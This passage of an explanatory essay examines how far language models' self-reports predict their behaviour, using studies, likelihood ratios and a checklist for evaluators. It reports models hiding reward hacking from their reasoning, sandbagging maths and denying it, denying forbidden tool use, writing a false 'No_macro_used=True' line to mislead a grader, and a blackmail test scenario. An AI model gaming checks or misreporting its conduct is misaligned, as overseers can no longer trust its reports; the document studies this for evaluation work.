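The researchers' explanation is that a model given several questions together can tell it is taking a personality test. Reversing the wording of the items reduced the shift but didn't remove it, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't be the whole cause. Alternatively, the model may try to stay consistent with the answers it has just given, so that slightly flattering early answers lead to more flattering ones. Under either explanation, the profile depends on the length of the questionnaire as well as on the model.

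*The Personality Trap* (2026) finds support for treating personality tests of language models as valid and reliable, but warns that the scores may partly reflect a tendency to give socially desirable answers. Such scores predicted behaviour poorly in experiments by Han and colleagues, so the warning deserves more weight than the endorsement.

The scales that detect flattering answers in people don't solve this problem either. A model trained to admit every mistake a user points out could truthfully agree with a statement that hardly any honest person would accept.

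Blandfort and Pawar found a more direct effect of wording in their test that offers extra points for wrong exam answers. When the question described the situation only in general terms, a small Gemini model predicted on average that it would pick the wrong answer 75% of the time. When it was told that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to 0%. A DeepSeek model's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. Explaining the measurement improved predictions on only one test, exam accuracy, where a model admits no wrongdoing whether it predicts high or low accuracy.

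Questions about a model's behaviour should therefore describe the action in morally neutral terms. "In how many of 20 cases would you choose the option worth more points?" is better than "How often would you cheat?" Asking in two or three ways, each in a new conversation, also helps. If one wording gives 75% and another gives 0%, neither figure is reliable. Pressing the model for a confession doesn't help. When Blandfort and Pawar discouraged answers of zero or quoted typical rates, the models admitted to more, but their answers tracked their behaviour less well.

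### Answers that training has rewarded

If raters in post-training always prefer "I have no feelings" to "I feel sad", a model will learn to deny having feelings whether or not it has any, so its denial is uninformative. A claim to have feelings would be equally uninformative if raters always preferred the opposite answer.

Training a model to express uncertainty has the same problem. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, instructed them not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it could train Claude to confidently deny having moral status, but that the evidence doesn't support such confidence. These policies are sensible, but they also mean that when Claude calls itself "genuinely uncertain" about its consciousness, a reader can't tell whether it has examined anything.

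Google accidentally showed what can happen when training penalises what a model writes. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

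If the signs of hacking rose in line with the hacking itself, 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking increased, and shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk. This was one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

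Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Some kinds of training on reasoning may still be harmless, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by a Google DeepMind team, describes a framework for identifying them.

Self-reports probably carry the same risk. If a developer penalises the answer "I would probably cheat here", the model can learn to cheat less or just to stop admitting it, and the second is often easier to learn. So when a new version of a model describes itself more favourably than the old one, the developer should show that the model's behaviour has improved too. Developers could also help readers by disclosing which answers about the model they trained directly.

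### What developers say about self-reports

Developers are cautious about these reports. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Eleos AI interviewed the model about its welfare for the system card, a document that describes the model's testing. Claude often talked as if it had experiences but said it was unsure whether it was conscious. Eleos warned against taking these answers at face value, partly because they changed easily with how the interviewer framed the question.

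Consistent answers wouldn't prove that a model is introspecting accurately either. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model put the probability that it was conscious at 15% to 20% under a variety of prompts. Training the model to give a standard answer could produce the same consistency.

In the constitution, Anthropic goes further and does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence of whether it is conscious, because those reports come partly from training data, including the constitution. For the same reason, it doesn't regard Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right. When Anthropic announced its interviews with models due for retirement, it made no commitment to act on the preferences they expressed.

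This caution is right for reports of consciousness, which nobody can check independently, but applying it to every kind of preference would be excessive. If a model says it dislikes writing insults, researchers can offer it a choice of tasks and see whether it avoids writing them. If it does, that choice may come from training too, but it would still show that the statement describes how the model behaves.

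### A proposal to train for accuracy

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long propose making models' self-reports more informative by training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers already know. Developers would also try to remove training incentives that bias a model's self-description, such as rewards for imitating people. Perez and Long hope the model would learn a general ability to examine itself, which it could then use to answer questions about suffering or desires, where researchers can't check the answers.

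Perez and Long suggest checking whether the reports are consistent across contexts and between similar models, whether they persist when someone tries to argue the model out of them, and whether evidence from inside the network supports them.

Self-reports can be consistent without being accurate. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, self-reports were very stable when repeated, with a reliability of .8 to .95. But on demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated .74 with one another and only .35 with the behaviour of the model that gave them.

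Experiments since 2023 give the proposal mixed support. Plunkett and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on accurate reports improved its reports about other preferences, but Blandfort and Pawar's training didn't carry over reliably to other behaviour. Even if training carried over well to every question researchers could check, a model might still talk about its feelings in phrases learned from people. This is why Perez and Long's last check, looking inside the network, is so important.

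### Reading the activations as well

The lie detector in the bogus pipeline is a bluff, but researchers can read some of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the model's activations at a single point in a text and describes them in words. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activations. The researchers train the two together to make the reproduction as close as possible, so the verbalizer has to include useful information in its description.

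They measure success as

1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activations and 1 if it reproduces them perfectly. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. But this score doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, so the researchers tested that separately.

One test concerned whether Claude Opus 4.6 realised it was being tested. In a safety evaluation, the model reads that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run it declined to, and its reasoning did not mention a test, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

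The researchers then looked at 16 evaluations. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any of the 50 indicated that the model thought it was in a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of the evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned a test. For comparison, they flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were about designing tests.

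Experiments also changed how often the flags appeared. Adding a "being tested" vector to the model's activations produced more flags, and subtracting it produced fewer, in all six evaluations where researchers tried this at a moderate strength. Making the prompts more realistic did not raise the rate in any of 11 evaluations, although several of the decreases were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that the method detects something absent from the model's output. The percentages are less reliable. Two flags in 50 sessions are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is hard to distinguish from the rate in ordinary use. The method also multiplies errors, because it flags a response if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in 100 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the method would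 flag 39% of responses by mistake. It can also miss things, because 50 points are a small sample of a long response. On the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly called the situation a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

The verbalizer also confabulates. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. It was right about a text's general theme more often than about specific details, and claims it repeated at several nearby points were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only its claims about the text, so nobody knows how often it is wrong about what the model was thinking.

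Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler than using the verbalizer, but the question might prompt it to reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, and it might not answer honestly. The verbalizer has less opportunity to pick up missed clues because it receives only the activations from one point. Its descriptions aren't fully independent evidence, though, since it is a copy of the same model and may add plausible guesses of its own. They are most useful as leads to check by other means.

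Another case in the study shows how such a description can help distinguish a model that doesn't know something from one that knows but doesn't say it. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to write a script without macros (small reusable pieces of code). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the script could see that this self-report was false, but not whether it was a careless mistake. The verbalizer's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, which makes a careless mistake less likely.

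Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several open models, but the method is too slow to use on everything because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each point it describes. An auditor would have to choose a few passages, such as one where a model states that it followed its instructions.

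## Working out how far a report should change an estimate

Most people who use a model can't inspect its activations. They have some idea of how it will behave, ask it, and must then decide how far its answer should change their minds. They can work this out roughly with a short calculation. The figures below are invented except where a source is named.

### A yes-or-no report

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would leak customer data under pressure. She asks the model, and it says it would not. Suppose also that 95% of models that wouldn't leak the data say they wouldn't, and so do 90% of models that would.

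Of 100 such models, 20 would leak the data, and 18 of those deny that they would. The other 80 wouldn't leak it, and 76 of those also deny that they would. So 18 of the 94 denials are false, and this model's denial lowers the chance that it would leak the data only from 20% to about 19%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It compares how common an answer is in the two groups:

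likelihood ratio of a denial = share of leaking models that deny it / share of other models that deny it

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Here the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.95 gives odds of 0.24, which is a chance of 19%. An admission has a ratio of 0.10/0.05, or 2, and would raise the 20% chance to 33%.

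If every model gives the same answer, the ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change. Blandfort and Pawar found an example in their test of forbidden tools, where all twelve model entries denied that they would ever use one. Three of the entries never did, but the other nine used one about 42% of the time on average, so no one could have told from the denials alone which group a model belonged to.

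Human denials can be much more informative, depending on who is answering. Williams, Rakovac and colleagues checked 1,901 people's answers about smoking against a urine test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine (*A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia*, 2020). The table applies the error rates from this study, and the invented ones for models, to the same starting chance of 20%.

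| Who answers | Deny it when it is true | Deny it when it is false | Likelihood ratio of a denial | 20% after a denial | 20% after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian men | 17% | 90% | 0.18 | 4% | 68% |
| Georgian women | 61% | 99% | 0.62 | 13% | 95% |
| Models (invented) | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 19% | 33% |

The real starting points differ, since the test identified 55% of the men and 12% of the women as smokers. A denial lowers the 55% to 19% and the 12% to 8%. So a woman who denies smoking is still less likely to smoke than a man who denies it, although her denial is weaker evidence. (Some of the "false" denials may have come from people who used e-cigarettes and truthfully answered that they didn't smoke tobacco.)

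Similar figures for models are hard to find. When Song and colleagues asked models about their working habits, the models named the right one 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. If each question had three equally common answers and the mistakes were spread evenly, a model's claim to have a habit would have a likelihood ratio of about 2. For a habit that only 10% of models have, the claim would raise the probability that the model has it from 10% to 19%, so the claim would still probably be wrong.

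To measure the ratio properly, researchers need models that they know have the behaviour. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as doing badly on maths questions asked in English, and to deny it. How often these models deny it reflects their training, so it can't show how often an ordinary misbehaving model would. But the experiment shows how much information a lie detector could add to a denial.

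The best detector was another model that read the reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 82%. If it did equally well on both, a warning from it would raise the evaluator's estimate from 19% to about 52%, and an all-clear would lower it to about 5%. Either result would change her estimate much more than the denial did. This detector had an advantage, though, because Cooney and colleagues had used the models' reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. The detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities scored between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

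### A report in the form of a number

Suppose a company has measured how often its model breaks a rule in many kinds of situation. The rates average 20%, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points. The model's predictions for those situations average 5%, with an SD of 5 points. For a situation the company hasn't measured, the model predicts 15%.

The best straight-line estimate is

average behaviour + r × (SD of behaviour / SD of reports) × (report − average report)

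With r = .24, the average that Blandfort and Pawar found when models saw the exact test items, this gives

20 + .24 × (10/5) × (15 − 5) = 24.8%

A prediction of 15% should raise an estimate of 20%, although it is the lower number, because it is two standard deviations above this model's usual prediction. If the model's predictions correlated perfectly with its behaviour, the company should expect behaviour two standard deviations above average, which is 40%. With r = .24, it should expect only about a quarter of that rise.

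The typical error shrinks from 10 points to 10 × √(1 − .24²), or 9.7. The table compares this with other ways of using the prediction.

| What the company does | Estimate | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the prediction at face value | 15% | 18.1 |
| Adds the average gap of 15 points | 30% | 10.0 |
| Ignores the prediction | 20% | 10.0 |
| Uses the formula | 24.8% | 9.7 |

Adding the average gap to each prediction removes the bias, but it still treats every difference between predictions as a real difference in behaviour. Here the corrected predictions are no more accurate than an estimate that ignores the predictions. To halve the error, r would have to be about .87.

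With these figures, the model's prediction improves the estimate only about as much as a single trial in the new situation would. Either would reduce the typical error to 9.7 points, whereas 20 trials would reduce it to about 6.5. Asking the model therefore makes most sense when even one realistic trial would be expensive or dangerous.

The company also needs a value for r. If it has compared predictions with behaviour in only 12 situations and found r = .24, the 95% confidence interval is about −.39 to .72, and the estimate could be anywhere from 12% to 34%. The right correlation also depends on the question. The .24 is for comparing situations, and someone comparing models needs a figure like the .09 that Contreras found.

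### Adding a report to other evidence

The company may already know how other models behave in the new situation. In that case, only the part of the report that this knowledge couldn't have predicted should change the estimate. The share of the variation in behaviour that the two sources explain together is

r² + (1 − r²) × p²

where r is the correlation between the outside evidence and the behaviour, and p is the partial correlation of the report, after allowing for the outside evidence. Blandfort and Pawar found an average r of .53 for the cross-model mean and an average p of .12 for reports based on the exact items. The share then rises from 28% to 29%. If the rates have an SD of 10 points, the outside evidence reduces the typical error to 8.5 points and the report reduces it further to 8.4.

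To update an estimate this way, the company first works out what report it would expect given the outside evidence. Suppose other models' behaviour suggests a rate of 26%, and the model usually predicts 7% when the outside evidence is like this. This time it predicts 15%, which is 8 points higher than expected. If the gap between actual and expected predictions has an SD of 5 points, the estimate rises by .12 × (8.5/5) × 8, or 1.6 points, to 27.6%.

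The 28% and 29% are only an illustration, because they come from squaring averages. The cross-model mean correlated .89 with behaviour on the test that offered points for wrong answers and −.09 with behaviour on the airline policy test. Those correlations average .40, which squares to 16%, but their squares, 79% and 1%, average 40%. Figures for the behaviour in question are better where they exist. For giving in to users, the figures were .67 and .21, and the explained share rises from 45% to 47%. For demographic bias, they were .31 and .15, and the share rises from 10% to 12%.

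Even these small gains may not appear in practice, because someone has to estimate how much weight to give the report, and a bad estimate can reduce accuracy by more than the report improves it. Blandfort and Pawar learned the weights for their development questions from some situations and tested them on others. Adding the reports raised the correlation for demographic bias from .49 to .53, but lowered it for exam accuracy from .78 to .76 and for airline policy from .32 to .23.

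### When to give a report more weight

More specific information makes a report more useful. If the company used the .04 that Blandfort and Pawar found for bare descriptions, its formula would turn the same prediction of 15% into an estimate of 20.8%, which is almost the same as ignoring the prediction.

A good record on similar work matters too, provided it covers enough situations. If r were .60, the estimate would be 32%, with a typical error of 8 points. The confidence interval for that r would run from about .04 to .87 if it were based on 12 situations, but from about .46 to .71 if it were based on 100.

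The report should also be more accurate than an outsider's guess. The clearest case so far is GPT-4o's reports about the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into it. Those reports explained 29% of the variation in its choices (r = .54).

Finally, a report can add more when the model behaves differently from other models. Suppose the partial correlation is .50. If other models' behaviour correlates .90 with this model's, the report explains another 5% of the variation in this model's behaviour. At a correlation of .10, it explains another 25%. However, an unusual model's reports can still be uninformative, as the airline policy test showed.

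### A checklist

1. Write down an estimate before asking the model. Use its own measured behaviour in similar situations if possible, and otherwise that of similar models.
2. Ask about a specific action in a specific situation. Put the same question to other models, and ask about AI agents in general. If the answers are all the same, keep the original estimate.
3. Find out how earlier reports compared with behaviour. For a yes-or-no report, this means how often models deny the behaviour when they have it and when they don't. For a number, it means the two averages, the two standard deviations and r.
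4. Calculate the new estimate, counting only what the report adds to the evidence already used.
5. Check whether the change affects the decision. If it does, run the model in that situation before relying on the report.

### Common mistakes

Consistent answers can be inaccurate, though readers often confuse consistency with accuracy. In Contreras's study, models' questionnaire scores correlated at .965 or higher across repeated runs but hardly tracked their behaviour. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies using short scenarios instead of statements to agree or disagree with, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (r = −.07). *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026) quotes a similar finding that Claude Mythos Preview's stated task preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted which harmless tasks it chose.

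A model that always gives the same answer provides only one piece of evidence, however often the evaluator asks. If she asked her question ten times and multiplied her odds by 0.95 for each denial, her estimate would fall from 20% to 13%, but she would be counting the same evidence ten times.

Another mistake is to apply a correction measured in one setting to a different one. *Change in bias in self-reported body mass index in Australia* (Hayes, Clarke and Lung, 2011) compared body mass index (BMI) calculated from people's stated height and weight with their measured BMI. Men's stated figures were 1.2 units too low in 1995 but only 0.6 too low in 2007–08. A correction based on the later survey would have removed only about half the bias in the earlier one.

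Hayes and colleagues think Australians had become more aware of their height and weight. But in the later survey, interviewers also measured people during the same interview, while in 1995 the measurement came two or three weeks later. People who expect someone to weigh them in a few minutes may answer more carefully.

The correction worked much better for estimating group rates than for classifying individuals, even in the survey it came from. It raised the share of men classed as obese from 22.5% to 26.3%, almost exactly the measured 26.4%. But the share of all participants placed in the wrong weight category fell only from 19.0% to 16.6%, and among people of normal weight that share rose from 9% to 15%.

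*Feasibility and validity of a statistical adjustment to reduce self-report bias*, a study of adolescents' height and weight, recommends that corrections for self-report bias be specific to the dataset, or at least to the country and population. A correction derived from people is even less likely to suit a language model. Models' errors can also change direction with the wording of the question. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of lying under pressure, models' estimates of how often they would lie were 34 points too low when they saw a description of the situation and 15 points too high when they saw the exact items.
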